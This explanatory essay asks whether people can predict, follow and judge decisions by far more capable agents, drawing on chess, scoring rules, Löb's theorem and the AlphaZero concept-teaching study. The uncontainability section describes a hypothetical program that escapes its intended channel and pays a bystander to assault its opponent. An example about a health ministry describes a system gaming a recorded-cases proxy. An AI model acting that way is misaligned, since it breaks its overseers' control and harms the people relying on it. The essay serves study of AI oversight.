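# Can people understand and evaluate far more capable decision-makers?

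## What it means to understand and evaluate a more capable agent

A person who relies on an agent that reasons much better than she does has to assess what it will do and why, and whether its decisions are good. The agent may be an AI system, a human expert or, in some philosophical theories, an idealised version of the person herself who has all the relevant facts and has thought about them for longer. The capability gap is the difference in reasoning ability between the agent and whoever assesses it. Small gaps are common, as when patients assess doctors or voters assess economists. Assessment is harder when the gap is so wide that the assessor could not have produced the decision and may not be able to check it either.

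Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system far more capable than its staff how to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance. The system recommends withdrawing two common drugs from use in alternating regions, for eighteen months at a time, and paying farms elsewhere to change how they house animals. Nobody at the ministry would have come up with this plan. The minister has to accept or reject it, even though the ministry's epidemiologists have read it and cannot tell whether the timetable matters or whether twelve months would work as well.

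Her staff might want to predict the system's decisions, which would mean knowing beforehand what plan it would recommend, or knowing now what it will recommend when the first year's data come in. They might want to predict the result, such as whether resistant infections will fall. They might want to follow the reasons, seeing why each consideration that led to the plan supports it. Or they might want to judge the plan's quality, meaning whether it was a good plan, and better than the alternatives, given what anyone could have known at the time. Quality is easy to confuse with the result, but the result also depends partly on luck, such as whether a new resistant strain arrives from abroad.

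Chess shows that a person can have some of these without the others. A novice playing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, can be nearly certain that she will lose, but she cannot predict the program's next move or follow its calculations if she is shown them. Deep Blue's own programmers could not predict its moves either. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), they knew that the program would steer towards winning positions but not which moves would take it there. If they could have predicted the moves unaided, they could have played at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this point into a general rule about smarter agents.

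A spectator with a copy of the same program on her phone can often predict its moves exactly without knowing what any of them is for. A strong player may fail to foresee a move but fully understand the reasons for it once a commentator has laid out the variations. The novice can infer from her defeat that the program played well overall, but she cannot tell which of its forty moves were the best available and which were slips she was too weak to punish. The ministry is worse off, because it will have nothing equivalent to the game's result for some years.

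The distinctions matter little in a simple enough game. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly and then check every move an opponent makes, however intelligent the opponent is. Checking becomes harder in domains such as public policy, where the agent can make moves the assessor has not thought of.

In a forum post, forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen proposed that people make forecasts now for a judge to settle after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He worried that the judge might be "too smart" for questions set by less intelligent beings, and that they might find its answers arcane and useless. He compared this with the danger of going too far in extrapolating a person's volition, which means working out what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. A reader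 objected that the forecasters would have to predict what someone smarter than themselves would say. Gooen accepted the point, asked whether there was much literature on it, and said he was unsure how serious a problem to expect.

### Kinds of capability gap

How serious it is depends partly on what the gap consists of. Sometimes the agent knows things that the assessor does not. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. He might not recognise it as a solution to anything, because he doesn't know the physics it depends on. He need not be a worse reasoner than the engineer who drew it, and after some years of teaching he could follow the reasons for the design. Without teaching, he could still feel the cold air from the running machine, but he could not judge the blueprint before anyone built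 it. The ministry is in roughly the same position with its plan.

An agent may be more capable than its assessor only because it thinks faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would get through some 2,700 years of thought in one of the masters' days. Vinge called this speed advantage "weak superhumanity" and thought it would let the prisoner talk his way out. An assessor can check any step of the fast thinker's reasoning, because she might have taken it herself. But 2,700 years of reasoning is too much for her to check in full, and a sample may miss the step that matters.

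Vinge contrasted this with "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the fast kind. More time and teaching may let people follow a future AI system's reasons if the gap between them is mostly one of speed and knowledge, but may not if it resembles the gap between dogs and people. Writers on the subject disagree about which kind of gap to expect, and this explains much of their disagreement over how far people could ever understand such a system.

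The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his idea of a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom added a collective form, made up of many smaller intellects working together, which is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast enough single mind could do nearly anything a collective could, with a possible exception where the members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches. The collective form looks easier to assess, since a team of people can divide up the parts to check, though nobody on the team may then understand the whole.

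A capability gap is also specific to a domain and comes in degrees. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* describes a scale on which a superhuman program always wins, an efficient one plays so well that human advice can't improve its play, and an optimal one plays perfectly. A superhuman program may not be efficient. It may beat every master and still have odd weak spots, where it occasionally makes a move that a master can see is wrong. This matters for anyone in the minister's position. If the system is not efficient, an epidemiologist who thinks she has found a mistake in its plan may be right. If it is efficient, she should conclude that she has probably overlooked something. She would therefore need to know whether the system is efficient, and she can't learn that from its average performance.

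The best programs now beat the best human players at chess and Go, and have played checkers perfectly since 2007. As of October 2026, no AI system has been shown to outperform people in practically all domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives outperforming people in this way as the usual meaning of "superintelligence", but criticises the scale from narrow to general to super. Policy advice like the ministry's has no record of won and lost games from which anyone could establish that an AI system is better at it than people.

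### Elo ratings and Brier scores

Where there is such a record, the Elo rating gives a measure of the gap. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and it turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. If one player leads the other by d points, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* reads the 400-point lead as odds of ten to one, which is exact only if nobody draws. A player who wins 82 games in a hundred, draws 18 and loses none also scores 0.91.

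Real results follow the formula only roughly. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) uses nearly 7.7 million games from 2016 to 2023. When a player rated 2500 had White against one rated 2300, White won 69.3 per cent of the time, drew 17.3 per cent and lost 13.4 per cent, for an average score of about 0.78. The formula, which does not account for colour, gives 0.76. At this level, moving first is worth about 36 rating points.

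A larger discrepancy had built up in the ratings themselves. In 2015 Milvang found that results from 2010 to 2014 did not match the official tables of FIDE, the international chess federation, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings to correct the mismatch. A player rated 1500 moved to 1700, and a player rated 1900 moved to 1940. This reduced the difference between them from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score from 0.91 to 0.80. The published gaps between weaker players had therefore been considerably too wide for years.

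Very wide rating gaps are hard to measure from direct play. A player should score about one point in every 100 games against an opponent rated 800 points higher, and about one in every 317 against an opponent rated 1,000 points higher. Telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of games, so a program's results against people give little idea of how far above them it is. Matches between programs of similar strength are more informative. A rating also measures only results. It can justify the novice's confidence that she will lose, but it does not help her follow a particular move or judge whether it was good.

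The Brier score measures something else, the accuracy of probabilities. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an awkward choice between saying what they thought and saying what would earn them a good mark. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the conflict. In the form now common for a single yes-or-no event, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give in their review, the score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier himself added up the squares for both outcomes, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

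To see why honesty pays, suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Honestly reporting a belief of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to look decisive raises it to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. The second term, q(1 − q), rewards work, because if she studies the weather maps, comes to a well-founded belief of 0.9 and reports it, her expected score drops to 0.09.

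Brier illustrated his score with ten forecasts from a period when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the single-event scale. Someone who could not tell one day from another could have scored no better than 0.21, by saying 0.3 every time, and a flat prediction of no rain would have scored 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest. There are many proper rules, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −log of the probability she gave to what happened, and it is far harsher on confident mistakes than the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel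 point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so evaluators have to choose a rule that suits their purpose.

Each of these rules needs a value for y, and forecasters call supplying that value resolution. If the ministry asks whether resistant infections will fall by a fifth within three years, someone can resolve the question by counting cases. But if it asks whether the plan was a good one, a judge has to decide, and an honest forecaster will report how likely she thinks the judge is to say yes, regardless of her own opinion of the plan.

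## Predicting the result without predicting the decision

Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital calls the general form of this point Vinge's principle. The principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, and it shows only that a weaker player will mispredict at least one move. The novice can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen when nothing else makes sense, and she may guess many of its routine moves. But if she were right 95 per cent of the time, she would still be wrong about two moves in a forty-move game, and those two might be enough to beat her. Equal skill isn't enough for perfect prediction either, because a player would also have to predict the opponent's oversights, which takes psychology as well as chess.

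One reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is right in principle, and Arbital's version of the rule covers only prediction without a machine's help. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At a minute per position, a person working without sleep would take about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations. The reader suggested that Deep Blue might therefore be faster than people without being more intelligent. That distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on the program, because she has no time to do the calculations herself.

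The novice can still predict the result. As a chess program improves, she becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty. Milder versions are common. A visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict his next turn, but she expects to reach the airport. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will come on. Both lack information, since the visitor doesn't know the streets and the thermostat's owner doesn't know next week's weather. The novice can see the whole position and still can't work out the program's next move.

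### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, devised a thought experiment to show how this differs from uncertainty about a random process. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the novice writes down a probability for every legal move. Suppose her probabilities are calibrated, so that Deep Blue plays about one in ten of the moves to which she gives 10 per cent. She needs no skill for this, since she could give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37 and be calibrated. She can do slightly better by giving lower probabilities to moves that lose a piece for nothing. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. If she gives a queen sacrifice 2 per cent, RandomBlue will play it one time in fifty.

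In any given position, her forecast of RandomBlue's next move is the same as her forecast of Deep Blue's, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue plays worse than she does because she always chooses the move she thinks best, while RandomBlue chooses good moves only some of the time.

Suppose the novice has an Elo rating of 1000, Deep Blue 2800 and RandomBlue 600. According to the Elo formula, she should score about 0.91 points a game against RandomBlue, and about one point in 31,600 games against Deep Blue. She can also use ratings to tell apart two players who are both far above her. If she watches a world champion rated 2800 play a grandmaster rated 2600, she can expect the champion to score 0.76 points a game. But believing that he is the better player doesn't change her forecast of any particular move, because she can only guess at good moves for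 either player.

A surprising move is bad news for the novice if Deep Blue plays it, but good news if RandomBlue does. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a certain queen sacrifice is sound, and that otherwise it just loses the queen. Suppose also, for simplicity, that Deep Blue will play the sacrifice if and only if it is sound. She should then think there is a 2 per cent chance that Deep Blue will play it, and RandomBlue will play it with the same probability. If Deep Blue plays it, she can be certain that it is sound, and she should expect to lose even sooner than she thought. If RandomBlue plays it, the chance that it is sound is still only 2 per cent, because the lottery doesn't depend on whether the sacrifice works, so she has probably won a queen.

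If nobody has told her which of the two she is playing, the sacrifice won't help her find out, because both were equally likely to make it. She needs separate evidence about whether it was sound. If she learns that it was, the odds that she is facing Deep Blue rise fiftyfold. The health ministry's staff are in the same position when their system recommends a plan that none of them expected, because they can't tell from their surprise whether it is brilliant or arbitrary.

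Making the same forecasts of the moves but different forecasts of the result would be inconsistent for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, since the moves settle the result. She could multiply her probabilities along every possible line of play to the end of the game, and she would get the same chance of winning for both players. She could also work out exactly what Deep Blue's program would do. She would then give its actual next move a probability of 1, and RandomBlue, choosing its moves according to her probabilities, would play exactly like Deep Blue.

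Real reasoners can't work out everything that follows from what they know. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a box containing a machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complicated to follow. Textbook models of rational action ignore this limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that such models let an agent represent its environment in every detail, whereas a real agent is part of its environment and needs a model small enough to fit inside the agent.

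The novice predicts the winner from Deep Blue's record and from knowing that it chooses its moves to win. She can't derive this forecast from her forecasts of single moves, because she can't combine their probabilities across all the possible lines of play. She should trust Deep Blue's record and aim over anything her move-by-move probabilities might imply, because those mostly reflect how little chess she knows.

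### When the result is predictable

Her confidence depends above all on knowing Deep Blue's goal. Suppose a saboteur reverses the program's scoring of positions so that it tries to get itself checkmated. It calculates as well as before, and its moves are just as hard to predict. But a novice who hasn't heard about the change will bet on Deep Blue, and the better the program is, the more likely she is to lose.

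Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe it was trying to win because, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible continuations. The ministry may know much less about its system. Suppose the developers trained it to reduce recorded cases of resistant infection, but the minister assumes that it aims to reduce infections. A plan that discouraged hospitals from testing would lower the number of recorded cases even if infections didn't fall. If the system chose that plan, the minister would be wrong to expect fewer infections because the system is so capable. She would be safer with a weaker system, which might not have found the plan.

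She also needs evidence that the system is competent at this kind of task. Without it, she is like the novice who doesn't know whether she is playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, and a strange recommendation may be a mistake. A good record in another domain is only weak evidence because, as explained earlier, capability is specific to a domain.

Finally, the result has to depend on skill. Nobody can infer that the more intelligent of two gamblers will win at roulette. Greater intelligence gives no advantage in tic-tac-toe either, because a competent person can always draw. Even in a complex domain, the starting position may matter more than skill. Without its queen, Deep Blue would probably beat a novice, but it should lose to a grandmaster who had time to think. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, overstates the handicap by claiming that no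 amount of chess ability makes up for a missing queen. A very capable adviser may likewise start from too weak a position to reduce infections by a fifth in three years if resistance is already too widespread.

### Cognitive uncontainability

All this assumes that the novice knows what kinds of things her opponent can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses cases where she doesn't, and calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the domain. The novice cannot think of every strategy a strong chess program might use on the board, but, as Arbital notes, she can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

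A person can be less sure of the result, even in a simple game, when an agent can affect the world in ways its designers overlooked. Arbital has an example of a perfect tic-tac-toe program that can only draw against a competent player. If the program could switch its own transistors to make a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the player in the face.

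Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which something a little like this happened. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeated variation and selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features the engineers thought relevant.

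The algorithm was much less capable than an engineer in general, but it was unpredictable because it searched among designs that an engineer would hardly consider. Less capable agents can therefore surprise people too, and Arbital suggests that most stories of AI systems doing surprising things are examples of this. Being unable to predict a system is poor evidence that it is more intelligent than the people assessing it, and no evidence that its decisions are good.

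Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can succeed by methods that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance, like the air conditioner in the eleventh century. Writers disagree about how common such methods will be. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects some of the arguments. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

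Some domains, however, are well understood. Chemists know enough about molecules to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of visiting aliens is also weak evidence that nobody can travel faster than light. These arguments rule out particular methods and work best in the physical sciences. They help a ministry much less when it wants to know how farmers, hospitals and bacteria will respond to a new policy.

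### Approving a more capable successor

An agent may itself have to assess a more capable agent, for instance when an AI system designs its replacement or rewrites its own program. MIRI researchers considered this case important. If people build a system that then improves itself far beyond their level, the outcome depends on how well the first version reasoned about the later ones. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the task of making sure that this reasoning, which the researchers called Vingean reflection, is sound.

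The first agent has to show something general about its successor, such as that every action the successor takes will be safe, without listing the actions. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if the first agent could work out what its successor would do in every situation and check that it approves, the successor would not be any smarter. They studied the problem in formal logic because engineers often use formal proof when they need great reliability, as with autopilot software, and an agent might want similar assurance before replacing itself.

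Agent A would build a successor, B. Both use the same formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for arithmetic. Each takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, so A must first prove that building B is safe.

A can begin by reading B's program. It can then prove in T that B will take an action b only if there is a proof in T that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, A also needs the following step:

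if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

If A knew which action B would take, A could ask for the proof and check it line by line. But A doesn't know, so it needs this step for every action B might take. The step looks harmless because A already relies on T for its own decisions.

A cannot prove this step in general because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. A could therefore prove the step for every action only if T proved that every action was safe, including the disastrous ones. T would then be useless for telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

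The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when adding "P is false" to T produces no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves P.

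So A can't approve B, even though B follows A's own rule and A has no particular reason to suspect it. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also stops A from endorsing its own future decisions, even if its capability doesn't change.

A can approve a successor B that uses T if the designers give A an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. But A's system is then stronger than B's, and B can approve only a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Each generation uses a weaker system than the last, although the purpose was to build more capable agents. The designers cannot avoid this by adding an axiom that the new system, including that axiom, proves only truths, because by Löb's theorem such a system would prove everything.

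*Working through a small tiling result*, another forum post, describes a different approach, which a commenter had suggested thirteen years earlier. ("Tiling" refers to agents that approve successors like themselves, which repeat like identical tiles on a floor.) A now has to prove only that B will have a proof of safety for each action, rather than that the actions will be safe. A can do this by reading B's program, without the step that Löb's theorem blocks. The post's author expects the method to be brittle. People who want to rely on B must still believe that what T proves is true, although A no longer has to.

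Other researchers hoped to avoid the obstacle by having agents use probabilities. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein warned that early attempts to combine probability with logic faced many of the same difficulties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are more hopeful in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they set out to prove the positive result that he had not supplied. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

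Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act in the way it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself, but the proof doesn't satisfy them because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust. In another version, the agent chooses a response to one situation at a time. It knows that its later self will follow the same rule, but not what that self will do. They prove that this agent does not prefer to modify itself either, and this result is closer to what Vingean reflection requires.

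The second proof needs some strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent's estimate of the value of its later choice must also be at least as high as if it had already worked out the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle. They call their results sketches and think such theorems are far from yielding practical advice.

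One use they hope for is determining when people can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions. The Löbian obstacle matters less for this use than it may seem, because it applies to agents that demand proof. The novice had no proof that Deep Blue would beat her, but its record and some knowledge of how it worked justified her confidence. Such evidence gives less assurance about a successor with no record yet, particularly if a mistake would be passed on to all later versions.

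### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI is unpredictable

Yampolskiy claims to prove that people cannot predict a superintelligent system. His proof is Vinge's principle in another form. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions would be as intelligent as it is, and by definition no person is. Like the principle, the proof doesn't apply to someone who predicts the system by running a copy of it, and it leaves open how often an unaided person would be wrong. Yampolskiy concludes only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance. He also suggests measuring unpredictability by how much the system's behaviour changes an observer's beliefs, and expects the surprise to grow with the difference in intelligence. RandomBlue is a counterexample to that expectation, because it surprises the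 novice as often as Deep Blue does but plays worse than she does. A player that chose among all legal moves with equal probability would be even harder to predict.

He supports his case with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "launch" at some point. It states that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property. Yampolskiy presents this as closely related to the unpredictability of AI.

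The theorem does not prevent anyone from knowing what a particular program will do. Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and then stops can see that it will never print "launch". A chess program that checks each move against the rules before playing it will never make an illegal move, and its programmers can prove this without knowing which legal move it will choose. Programmers can keep to designs about which they can prove such things, so they don't need a method that works for all programs. The theorem also applies to payroll programs as much as to advanced AI, and people can predict what payroll programs will do, so the theorem alone does not make superintelligent systems unpredictable.

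Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. But he reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes of this kind and found that some were predictable on a larger scale, if one ignored the small details. The novice is in a similar position with Deep Blue, since she can forecast the result but not the moves.

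People might predict some things about very capable agents without knowing their particular decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and thought that anyone who knew its creators' values could say roughly what the world would become. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. In an example from Arbital, people find an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that it was a well-designed way of moving energy, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. Bostrom's second prediction does require knowing the agent's values, so it will be as unreliable as the guess about them.

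The chess programmers know something about all of their program's moves without being able to predict any of them, so Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability does not show that completely safe AI will always be impossible. A better reason for doubt is that a proof about a program covers only what is in the description of the world it was based on. Bird and Layzell's circuit used something that no such description would have contained. The proof also has to be about the right property. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that an artificial general in charge of a whole war would be a different problem. Anyone verifying the general's behaviour would first have to say what counts as acceptable conduct in strategies nobody has thought of yet.

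## Whether a more capable agent's reasons can be explained to us

A health ministry may want its AI system to explain a plan so that the ministry's epidemiologists can follow it. More time and teaching could make this possible if the system is only faster and more knowledgeable than they are, but not if they lack the capacity to understand its reasons, as dogs lack the capacity to understand many of ours.

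### Universal explainers and cognitive closure

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch rejected this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. He argued that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

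Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. He reasons from computers. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can run, given enough time and storage, so both are universal in that sense. He holds that human brains are universal too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considered whether another kind of being might have special hardware adapted to concepts that people can't form. He answered that a universal computer can imitate special hardware, though more slowly.

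The facts about computers show that a person with enough paper and time could carry out any calculation that a more capable agent carries out, but not that she would understand it. Someone who spent 380 years working through one second of Deep Blue's search would know which move scored highest, but might understand no better than before why it was good. A contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objected that any understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together, not to her brain alone. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) adds that computers that can run the same programs in theory differ greatly in what they can do with finite memory and speed.

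So Deutsch needs a further claim, that people can form any concept an explanation might require. The best evidence for this is what people have already explained. They worked out quantum theory, for example, although nothing in the lives of early humans required it. But the explanations people have found are weak evidence about whether there are others they can't find.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some problems are probably beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form only concepts copied from what it perceives. This mind might notice that melting needs explaining, but it could never explain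 why solids melt because it could never arrive at the idea of an atom. Human minds also work in a particular way, and McGinn sees no reason to expect that way to be adequate for every problem people can recognise.

Deutsch says that believing in things people can never understand amounts to believing in the supernatural. McGinn's example of monkeys is a good answer to this, because monkeys can't understand electrons, yet electrons aren't supernatural.

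McGinn thought that human minds are unable to understand how brains produce consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he conflates being unable to represent the right answer with being able to represent it but never feeling that it makes sense. Physicists, for example, can write down quantum theory, teach it and make very accurate predictions with it, though many admit that they have no intuitive grasp of it. If a more capable agent's reasons were like that, people could still check and use them.

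McGinn shows that we can't assume people are able to understand everything, but not that the reasons for any particular decision are beyond human understanding. The monkey example may also mislead, because monkeys have no language or mathematics with which to extend their concepts.

Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation may take too long to follow. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 44 million words a year, so an explanation of 44 billion words would take her a thousand years. The minister, who has to decide by the spring, could in practice no more understand it than a monkey can understand electrons. Deutsch could reply that faster brains or better tools would help, but the people who have to assess the system now don't have them.

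The effort needed to explain a decision depends on whether a shorter explanation exists, and sometimes one may not. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and strong players can see no plan in most of them. The moves are right because every alternative fails or takes longer, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to show this is to go through the alternatives. The objection that explanations take too much effort doesn't show that most decisions are like this. A decision may take a vast search to find and still rest on an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

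### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Researchers can use chess to test how much of a superhuman system's knowledge people can learn. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for ideas that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

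When the network processes a position, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie in that direction. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. Write z⁺ for the activations at some step of the preferred line, z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, and v for the direction. They looked for the v that made

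|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

The condition requires the preferred line always to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the sum small favours directions that use few of the network's numbers, so each direction is more likely to represent a single idea. They wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they searched only positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

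This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To be useful, a concept had to be teachable to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific to the concept. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

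To test the concepts for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and measured how well they could rebuild each concept from the activations in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's positions always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both stages. The novelty test is indirect because it compares positions from games, as AlphaZero represents them, rather than what the players know, so a grandmaster may already know an idea that passes the test because it rarely comes up in human games.

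Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, thank the four grandmasters by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each player was given three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players first tried to find the best move unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices and main lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles shared a concept, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

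| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.) Together, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

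In one successful example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was wrong with the alternative. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

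Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's first move in an early puzzle but missed the quiet queen move that was meant to follow. In a later puzzle, the player wrongly rejected a pawn advance because of a reply that AlphaZero evaluated as harmless. The researchers concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

With so few players and puzzles, the totals could easily have come out differently. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The average comes from 13 results: eight rises, three with no change and two falls. These are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to eleven, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

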